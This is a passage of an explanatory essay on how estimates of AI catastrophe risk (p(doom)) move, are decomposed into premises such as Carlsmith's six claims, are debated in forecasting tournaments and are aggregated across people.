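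The squared changes of someone who starts at 50% should therefore add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is settled, or to less if it never is. Because the changes are squared, small ones add very little. A one-point move adds 0.0001, so a single 16-point move adds as much as 256 one-point moves. A person who started at 50% and moved by exactly one point a week would take 2,500 weeks on average, or about 48 years, to reach certainty. Frequent changes of about a point are therefore not a sign of confusion, and *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses this reasoning to argue that a calibrated person who thinks about AI often enough will move by a point or more in many weeks.

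### Christiano's swings

Christiano's imaginary answers move far more. Suppose he went from 50% to 66%, then to 33%, then back to 50%. The squared changes are 0.0256, 0.1089 and 0.0289, which add up to about 0.163. In three days, that is nearly two thirds of the 0.25 expected in total from a coherent estimate that starts at 50%, and he would be exactly as uncertain as when he began. A second cycle would take the sum past 0.25.

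Two cycles alone would prove little, because the budget is an average and a coherent person can easily exceed it. Someone watching a close football match might go through the same numbers twice in an afternoon. If movement averages 0.25 and can never be negative, it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. In a draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) lower this 5% cutoff to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and their numerical work suggests the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. If Christiano repeated his cycle every three days, he would pass 1.31 on the 25th day and 2.07 on the 38th. After that, we could say with some confidence that he wasn't just responding coherently to evidence, whatever evidence he had seen.

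A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay worked out a tighter limit for swings between fixed levels. Suppose a coherent person's credence in catastrophe goes from 20% to 30% and back. The rise multiplies the credence by 1.5, so its probability is at most 2/3. The fall raises the credence in no catastrophe from 70% to 80%, so its probability is at most 7/8. A full swing up and back therefore has a probability of at most 2/3 × 7/8, or about 58%. Ten in a row have a probability of less than half a percent, so a coherent person can't expect to spend the next year alternating between the two estimates.

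By the same calculation, when Christiano's estimate is 50%, he should give at most about a 25% chance (50/66 × 34/67 × 33/50) that it will rise to 66%, fall to 33% and return to 50%. He should give at most a 6.4% chance that this will happen twice, and at most a 1.6% chance that it will happen three times.

These small probabilities apply only to a pattern named in advance. If we looked back over a year of a researcher's estimates, we could always find some levels that the estimates happened to cross several times, and the exact sequence would look very improbable even if every change had been justified. The cutoffs for total movement avoid this problem because they cover every pattern of ups and downs.

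Christiano more or less named his pattern in advance when he told readers to expect different numbers on different days. Suppose his answers are a stable credence of 50% plus independent daily noise, with the standard deviation of 13.5 points calculated earlier. The squared difference between one day's answer and the next averages twice the square of 0.135, or about 0.036. At that rate he uses up the whole budget in about a week, and more than 50 times over in a year.

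His estimates are incoherent because, on a day when he says 66%, he knows that his answers over the coming weeks will average about 50%. By the martingale property, his credence that day should already be about 50%. The 66% can still be an honest report of how things seem to him that morning.

### Forecasters, an algorithm and markets

Few people have recorded their p(doom) often enough for anyone to add up the squared changes, but Augenblick and Rabin did this for other questions. They used 3,408 people's estimates of the chances of 291 world events, made between 2011 and 2014 in the forecasting tournament that Satopää and colleagues also analysed. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. The excess was partly a personal trait, since people whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The correlation between the two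 halves was 0.23 for everyone and 0.71 for those who gave more estimates than average.

One possible explanation is that the forecasters held coherent beliefs but reported them noisily. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for beliefs near 50%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which they considered implausibly high. The experiments on airports imply roughly as much noise, though their instructions probably added to it.

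Noise of that size produced an excess of only 20% because the forecasters gave an average of about two estimates per question before the outcome was known. Each estimate adds noise to the total, so a researcher who gave a p(doom) every morning would show a much larger excess, even if each estimate were no noisier than the forecasters'.

Augenblick and Rabin also tested Fangraphs, a website whose algorithm estimates a baseball team's chance of winning after each play. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, the odds in more than 286,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, and the excess shrank to 1.2% when they left out the smallest trades. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, found more excess movement in beliefs about American share prices, which they inferred from the prices of options.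 They could often explain it only by assuming implausibly strong aversion to risk, and sometimes even that wasn't enough.

### Noise, overreaction and forgetting

Besides noise, excess movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to prior beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a small error of the second kind, in which a person shrinks the logarithm of their existing odds to 85% of its proper size at each step before adding the new evidence. Over 20 steps, that person's estimate moves 66% more than it should. Underreaction to evidence and confirmation bias (clinging to an existing view) generally produce too little movement.

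A person can also make opposite errors at different times. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). On most days, an AI researcher sees weak evidence at best, such as a colleague's gloomy remark or a slightly better benchmark score. If researchers behave like the people studied, they change their estimates too much on those days and too little when something important happens. These errors might cancel out, so that the total movement in their estimates looks rational.

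For the same reason, a steady estimate doesn't prove that someone is reasoning well. It doesn't prove that they are ignoring the evidence either. If a catastrophe would come without warning, a coherent person's credence might hardly move for years, and Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record of estimates can be too steady to be rational.

Carlsmith was not sure that the ordinary limits apply to people like Christiano and himself. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that a person can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. The derivation of the martingale property, by contrast, assumes that you will still know tomorrow everything you know today.

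Augenblick and Rabin describe an extreme case, a person who forgets all earlier evidence and reports a belief based only on the latest piece. This person's credence never settles, so its total movement has no limit. Yet the person is well calibrated, meaning that when they say 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. Each answer is a reasonable response to the evidence they have in mind, but they would do better to write the evidence down and use all of it.

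The budget applies only while the question stays the same. "Doom within ten years" covers a different ten-year period each year, so an estimate of it can keep rising and falling indefinitely. The date by which someone expects human-level AI has no similar limit either, unless we also know how uncertain they are about it. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, a forecast date can jump by decades, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of such jumps could be likely for some coherent person.

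Even where the limits apply, they don't show which day's number was right. Excess movement could mean that Christiano was too worried at 66%, too relaxed at 33%, or wrong on both days. Carlsmith warns against using coherence as a reason to stick to an old number. He put the risk at 5% in a 2021 report and soon more than doubled it. By the rule about large rises, he should have thought such a rise less than 50% likely when he wrote the report. He allows that he may have since seen enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but thinks the 5% may also have been simply wrong, in which case it was "best to just say oops".

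## How does a quick estimate differ from a considered one?

A researcher can think about AI for years and still produce a p(doom) in a few minutes. For example, a commenter under Christiano's post, apparently Richard Ngo, called his figures a quick sketch. He kept them basic because he doesn't usually try to produce accurate credences on such questions and doesn't find them very useful.

Ngo made three judgements. He was unsure whether people would solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) before an AI could take over the world, and gave alignment a 60% chance of coming first. He thought there was a 10% chance that people would cause an existential catastrophe by misusing AI, for example to make weapons. And he reserved 33% for "Knightian uncertainty", by which he meant the chance that events wouldn't fit any of his categories. You get his totals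 if you set aside the 33%, then the misuse, and split what remains 60 to 40:

takeover = 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24%

doom (takeover or misuse) = 24% + 0.67 × 0.1 = 31%

fine = 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36%

The 31% isn't a complete p(doom), because some of the futures that Ngo couldn't picture might also be catastrophic. If all of those futures were catastrophic, the total would be 64%. If the same share of them were catastrophic as of the futures he could picture, it would be 46%, which is also Christiano's figure for an irreversibly ruined future. Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, but guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit credences are on this subject. He wrote that his own did little more than put numbers on his basic stance that an AI takeover could really happen and that the world is robust against extinction but not against takeover.

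Another reader asked Christiano how far his probabilities would move if he reviewed all the public information and thought really hard. The reader wanted to know how much of the uncertainty came from Christiano's own imprecision, which more work can remove, and how much came from things nobody knows.

### Changing a probability by thinking

A considered estimate can differ from a quick one even if you have learned nothing new about the world in between. Suppose you are estimating the probability that 2,021 is prime. About 13% of whole numbers near that size are prime, so you might start there. Then you notice that it is odd, which doubles the figure to 26%. Its digits add up to 5, so it isn't divisible by 3, and the figure rises to 39%. It doesn't end in 5, which raises the figure to 49%. Finally you notice that it is 4 less than 45 squared, so it equals 43 × 47, and the probability drops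 to zero.

The statistician I. J. Good called such numbers evolving probabilities, and later dynamic probabilities. One of his examples was chess, where the position already determines who would win with perfect play, but a player who examines more moves keeps revising their estimate. Standard Bayesianism doesn't allow this kind of revision, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. A coherent person should have given 2,021 a zero probability of being prime from the start. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1967, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that real people have to work out the consequences of what they believe. He wanted a theory that would hold them only to the consequences they had worked out.

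In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 once someone proves the statement. It keeps adjusting the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. In the long run, the prices of provable statements approach 1 and the prices of disprovable ones approach 0. A probability can therefore be reasonable, in at least one precise sense, before the thinking is finished. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees don't establish how good a particular price is on a particular day.

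Some changes in p(doom) are like the changes about 2,021. Someone who reads no news for a month might still become more worried after realising that the safety plan they were relying on needs rival governments to cooperate. Unlike a bad mood, that realisation is something they can write down and check again next week.

### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote a long analysis to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by controlling people.

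Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same six claims to superforecasters. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

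| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters' median | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
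| Some of those deployed seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. On the third claim, for example, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but he also expected testing to reveal many problems before release, and companies to fear lawsuits and regulation if they released a doubtful system. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control.

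The superforecasters thought the first three claims together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did. But they gave disempowerment a 5% chance, against his 40%, which lowers the final product by a factor of eight. They also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was particularly reluctant to defer to them on this, because he saw it as largely an ethical question.

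Twelve other people had already reviewed the report and given their own estimates. The lowest overall estimate was Thorstad's one in five million, mostly because Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third claim and 0.5% to the fifth. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who expected society to respond incompetently even if it received clear warnings. The median was just under 3%. Careful people who had read the same long argument, broken into the same steps, therefore gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of nearly four million.

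Carlsmith said that his own total also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he tried low and high values for his six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

If he raised each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%, the product would double to 10.4%. None of those changes would look large on its own, but a gloomy mood could cause them all at once.

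### How multiplying can mislead

The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole catastrophe was 1%. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake. For example, three forecasters might judge two steps. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, and the medians multiply to 1%, even though two of the three forecasters think the overall chance is 9%.

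But multiplication can also mislead a single person, because people are often reluctant to say that something is almost certain. If a catastrophe required ten steps, each with a true probability of 99%, its probability would be about 90%. Someone who gave each step only 90% would get about 35%, and dividing the story into more steps would lower the answer further. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether it explained the difference between their multiplied and direct answers.

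A second problem is treating connected steps as independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step is then 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 3%. The chance that all five happen is actually almost 30%, because the steps tend to happen together. Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, since he asked for the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. In the example, the second step has an 82% chance of happening once the first has happened. But forecasters have to fully imagine a world in which the earlier claims are true, and Carlsmith warned that this is difficult.

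His six claims also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Systems that fall short of his definition might also seek power. He thought such cases would add perhaps a percentage point or two, so his 5% was closer to a lower bound than a full estimate. He was not estimating the risk of catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as those in which people misuse AI.

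In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the argument lists what must go wrong for humanity to suffer a catastrophe, when it could instead list what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares had a similar objection. If safety required five things to go right, and each had an 80% chance given the others, humanity would have only a 33% chance of being safe. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps tends to lower the probability of the conclusion, so a person may come out more optimistic after listing steps towards doom than after listing steps towards safety.

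Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, also raised the multiple-stage fallacy. His probabilities for the six claims multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He may have been allowing for routes to catastrophe that the claims leave out, or distrusted the multiplication.

A direct guess at the answer can go wrong in the opposite direction, because a detailed story can feel more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and this group gave higher probabilities on average. Yet a suspension is at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together. Someone who reads a vivid account of an AI takeover and then names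 a probability can make the same mistake without it showing in their answer.

One precaution is to estimate the same thing in several ways. Carlsmith tried a version with three claims, which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and these also multiply to about 5%. In another version, he estimated the chances that things would go well. However, he deliberately made his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims. A better test would be for someone else to try both versions without knowing the first result.

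### Correcting the result afterwards

Carlsmith had two doubts about his argument as a whole. The argument described "a very specific way things could go", and he felt that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his six numbers, so it's impossible to say what he would have answered without those doubts.

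One forum author made the correction as a separate step, which shows how much it mattered. The podcaster Liron Shapira had listed eleven claims, and he thinks anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. One claim was "AGI isn't coming soon" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In 2025 the forum author estimated how likely each claim was and got an inside-view probability of doom of 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the author, who reduced it to 3.38% because past prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers and officials, who should have known best, didn't seem alarmed.

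A year later the author tried again. The inside view had risen only to 42.22%, but the author had lost confidence in most of the corrections. Failed prophets had mostly been cranks, whereas some of the people warning about AI were leading scientists. The developers and officials had begun to sound alarmed. Only the superforecasters remained, and the author gave their estimate a weight of 60%, down from 80%. Their median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, so the new result was

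0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

If the author had scaled down the new inside view by the same proportion as the old one, the result would have been 3.8%. Nearly all the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% therefore came from the change in the correction. The eleven claims took up most of the work but contributed less than half a percentage point.

The author admitted that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. With the previous year's 80%, the answer would have been about 9%, and with 40% about 26%. Keeping the 60% weight but averaging the logarithms of the odds would have given about 5%. The superforecasters' figure also concerns a much milder event than doom. A reader who sees only 17.42% might think the estimate is precise to two decimal places, but a single debatable choice can move it by 10 points or more.

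### Months of argument

People who reach different estimates after careful thought might hope to settle their disagreement by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

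The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. People forecast alone, then in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after their mixed team had seen another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so on distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to understand each other's views, though someone could do well by knowing the prevailing opinion without knowing whether it was right.

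Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers wanted subject experts and skilled forecasters, known as superforecasters, to converge by talking to each other. Few people changed their minds. The median AI expert finished with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The organisers were puzzled that participants could exchange millions of words, with money at stake, and still not converge.

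One participant offered a simpler explanation in a comment on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters. They said that people had hardly argued, at least in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. Another participant said the tournament had felt like a drag at times and the money was one of the reasons for carrying on. These two people can't speak for all 169 participants, but the length of a tournament is clearly a poor measure of how much anyone thought about AI.

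The Forecasting Research Institute then organised a more focused attempt, which Rosenberg (2025) describes in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group consisted of experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a fall in the world's population to under a million that lasts for a million years. According to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such an event by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups' estimates changed little over the course of the project.

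This time the participants had looked for why they disagreed, by searching for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates most. Neither side expected the next few years to prove the other right. The answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe effects included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Some of the disagreement about this century may therefore be about how fast things will happen. We can't tell how much, because the longer question also covered much milder outcomes, which the sceptics may have had in mind.

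Carlsmith responded to the superforecasters' 1% much as the participants responded to one another. He lowered his estimate, but not by much. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also noted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. Two people who reason like this can hold very different estimates for a long time, because each has already discounted the other's opinion.

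### What the extra work buys

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers put the overall risk at 2%, and they would have seemed to agree if they had published only that number. One of them, the philosopher David Wallace, gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but a 95% chance of a trillion dollars of damage if Carlsmith's first three claims were true. The other, who was anonymous, gave 90% and 10% for the same two questions. If a company built an affordable APS system tomorrow, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's about 2.5%. With the separate estimates, readers can see what each reviewer would need to learn to change their mind, and can challenge one figure without rejecting the rest.

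Writing an estimate down in parts can also make it less noisy. The question stays the same from month to month, and the written reasons partly make up for different considerations coming to mind on different days. But Carlsmith's estimate still varied with his moods. His range of 1% to 10% is narrower in percentage points than Christiano's range of 33% to 66%, but it corresponds to an elevenfold change in the odds, compared with a fourfold change for Christiano's.

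Involving other people reduces noise more reliably, as teamwork did in the geopolitical tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. This result comes from short-term questions whose answers are now known.

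Nobody has shown that a considered p(doom) is more accurate than a quick one. Carlsmith spent months researching his 5% estimate and Ngo did very little research for his 31%, but the estimates are about different events and neither can be scored against an outcome. We also can't use accuracy on nearer-term questions to decide whose reasoning to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters, whose estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, were about equally accurate on the 38 questions scored.

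## What can a single probability mean when the odds are unknown?

Nobody can derive Carlsmith's 5% or Ngo's 31% from past cases or an accepted theory, but Bayesians think such numbers still have a clear meaning. A person who is unsure how AI will turn out has several models of the future in mind, each giving catastrophe some probability. The person's credence is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each model is to be right.

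Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to alignment being very hard, in which case she thinks catastrophe is 80% likely. She gives a 50% chance to its being moderately hard, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance to its being easy, with a 1% risk. Her credence in catastrophe is

0.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 21.3%

None of her models gives a risk near 21%. Three quarters of the total comes from the model in which alignment is very hard, which she thinks is probably wrong. So 21.3% is the weight she should give to catastrophe when she has to decide now, before she can find out which model is right, rather than her guess at a hidden quantity that a better instrument could measure.

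### Bets and unavoidable choices

The traditional argument for having a single probability uses bets. Suppose someone will sell you two tickets. One costs $30 and pays $100 if an event happens, and the other costs $60 and pays $100 if it doesn't. You can buy both for $90 and collect $100 whatever happens. If the prices instead added up to $110, and the seller would also buy tickets at those prices, you could sell them both tickets and make $10. Someone who buys and sells at the same prices can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $100, just as the probabilities of the event happening and not happening add up to 1.

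People can avoid this trap by refusing to bet, or by buying only at low prices and selling only at high ones, but it is harder to refuse a choice. If a government can spend $10 billion to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the spending is worth it on average when the disaster is more than 1% likely. A minister who spends nothing because the probability is unknowable makes the same choice as one who thinks it is below 1%. The choice shows only whether the minister is acting as if the probability were above or below 1%, not a precise credence. Even that inference holds only if the minister is trying to get the best result on average, which some people reject as a goal when the odds are unknown.

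*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI case with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Like people who worry about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials from which to get objective probabilities. The paper argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on experts' qualitative judgements, and that we have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a rough estimate, but it gives us no way to choose between conflicting ones.

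### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives five arguments for putting probabilities on unique events. The simplest is that we already describe such events as likely or unlikely, and numbers do this better. Experts might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Mars by 2050, but the same words apply to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. In the debate about AI, it would cover both Carlsmith's 5% and the median superforecaster's 0.38% in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

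Alexander thinks critics who say a percentage claims more knowledge than anyone has misunderstand what a probability describes. He asks for the chance of heads on a fair coin, on a coin that you think is biased in an unknown direction, and on an unknown process whose outcomes he has divided into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. You know much less about the third than about the first, but the answer is 50% each time. The number describes how likely heads is relative to tails, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask separately.

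In the third case, the 50% comes from the labels. Alexander could have swapped "heads" and "tails" without your noticing, so you have no reason to favour either. Nobody has shuffled the labels on "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world". Alexander says that someone with literally no knowledge of the matter should still say 50%, and that this sounds absurd only because we do know things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. But that person's answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If they give equal weight to catastrophe and no catastrophe, they get 50%. If they give equal weight to extinction, survival under the permanent rule of machines, and a good future, they get 67%, because the first two are both existential catastrophes. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the Increments podcast hosts answered all five of his arguments,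 attacked his use of 50%, and stressed that people should make their assumptions explicit.

Alexander's best argument is about a team of forecasters called Samotsvety. If they say a president is 17% likely to be impeached, that number has some useful properties. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters and prediction markets tend to arrive at similar numbers, and the estimate changes with the news by amounts that most people find sensible. An oil trader who relied on such estimates would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that the number still isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability", and says his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

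Each of Samotsvety's questions is about a unique event, so their record refutes the claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. It gives much less support to the 20% estimate, because nobody has a record of calibration on human extinction, and careful forecasters haven't converged on its probability, even after months of discussion in the tournament. A good record on impeachments might carry over to AI, but that would be an assumption.

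Alexander also defends people who cite an expert's estimate, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. He compares this to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but both are evidence that informed people have found some arguments convincing, and you can read those arguments yourself. The comparison is fair for one expert, but climatologists are persuasive as a group because they agree, while AI researchers' estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

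He accepts that people hold their probabilities about AI less firmly than those about Mars, and both less firmly than a weather forecaster holds a chance of rain. He thinks a number is still the best way to express a weakly held opinion, but it would then help to know how weakly the opinion is held.

### Two people at 50%

Suppose a company's AI models each have the same unknown chance of passing a safety test. Anna knows nothing about the company and thinks every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Ben started with the same belief, but he has since seen 98 of the company's models take the test, and 49 passed. Both now say the next model is 50% likely to pass.

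Statisticians describe beliefs like these with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The probability of a pass on the next test is a/(a + b). Each pass adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Anna has a Beta(1,1) distribution and Ben has a Beta(50,50). If the next model passes, they change their estimates as follows:

Anna: 1/2 becomes 2/3, or 67%

Ben: 50/100 becomes 51/101, or 50.5%

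It would take 50 passes in a row to bring Ben to 67%. His credence is more resilient than Anna's, meaning we should expect further evidence or thought to move it less.

If they have to bet on the next test alone, they should accept the same odds. The difference matters when they can wait or investigate, because Anna would learn a lot from one more test and Ben would learn almost nothing. It also matters when they bet on several tests at once. Ben thinks the next two models have about a 25% chance of both passing. Anna thinks the chance is 33% (1/2 × 2/3), because a first pass would raise her probability of a second to 2/3.

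Anna's possible estimates after one test, 67% and 33%, are almost exactly the numbers that Christiano said he might give on different days, but this doesn't show that his 50% has very little resilience. Anna's swings shrink as she learns. If she sees a pass and then a failure, she returns to 50%, and the next result can take her only to 60% or 40%. Christiano's swings came without new evidence, so they don't have to shrink. They reflect noise in his answers, and someone who is inconsistent at turning beliefs into numbers could still hold beliefs that evidence would hardly change.

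*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) proposes that people state their estimate along with its resilience, meaning how far they expect it to move. If your best guess is 0.37 but you are very unsure of it, Lewis would prefer you to give the 0.37 and add, for example, that another hour's thought might double or halve it. You could also attach a standard error of about 0.1. Lewis thinks that saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" instead throws away information without telling anyone how unsure you are.

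Rounding distorts an estimate most when someone multiplies the rounded numbers. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his six premises multiply to 5.1%. If you round each of them to the nearest 10%, the product is 6.3% when you round every 5 up and 4.1% when you round every 5 down, and this difference comes entirely from the rounding rule.

A statement of resilience has to obey the martingale property, which means that the current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates. Suppose someone says 0.37 and expects an hour's thought either to double it to 0.74 or to halve it to 0.185. They must think halving is twice as likely as doubling, because otherwise the average wouldn't be 0.37. If they think the two are equally likely, their estimate should already be about 0.46.

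The statement also has to specify what might move the estimate. An hour's thought, a conversation with a well-informed opponent and ten years of AI progress could move it by very different amounts. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their estimates over the whole project, so their numbers were resilient to argument. That doesn't show that they would be as resilient to seeing machines outperform people at every job. An estimate of resilience can also be wrong. Before Carlsmith raised his 2021 estimate of 5%, he might well have told his readers that he didn't expect to double it within a year.

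### Mean or median?

Anna's beliefs show that one number can stand for a wide range of possible risks. The several ways to choose that number can give very different results for AI.

Suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps. You don't know how likely either step is, but you think each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely combinations, and they give these risks:

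10% × 10% = 1%

10% × 90% = 9%

90% × 10% = 9%

90% × 90% = 81%

The mean of the four is 25% and the median is 9%. You could truthfully say both that the risk is probably no higher than 9%, since this is true in three of the four cases, and that your probability of catastrophe is 25%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a well-known essay by Alex Bates, depends on this difference. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body that wanted to know whether its probabilities for AI were wrong. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's six steps. His version assumed that someone builds AGI, and excluded catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving it destructive tasks. He then picked a respondent's answer at random for each step separately, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of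 the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure for the risk was 1.6%.

Low results are so common because one low answer is enough to produce them. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%, and even a 100% for the sixth step can't raise it.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. In the two-step example, this method would give about 12.5%. Other ways of combining the same people's answers give much higher figures.

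| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask each person for the overall risk, then average | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then take the ordinary mean | about 17% |
| Mix different people's answers at random and multiply, then take the ordinary mean | about 10% |
| Mix and multiply in the same way, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

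(The averages in the first two rows are geometric means too, but taken before any multiplying or without it, so they don't have the same effect.)

Several readers of the essay replied that anyone deciding what to do about the risk needs the ordinary mean. In the earlier example of four equally likely risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe is worth $1, $9, $9 or $81, depending on which risk is the real one, so it is worth $25 to someone who can't tell. Someone who went by the median, 9%, would sell it for $10 and over many sales would lose an average of $15 per sale. The same calculation applies to money spent on prevention. A measure that costs 15% of the damage and is certain to prevent it is worth buying at the mean risk of 25%, but someone who went by the median would turn it down.

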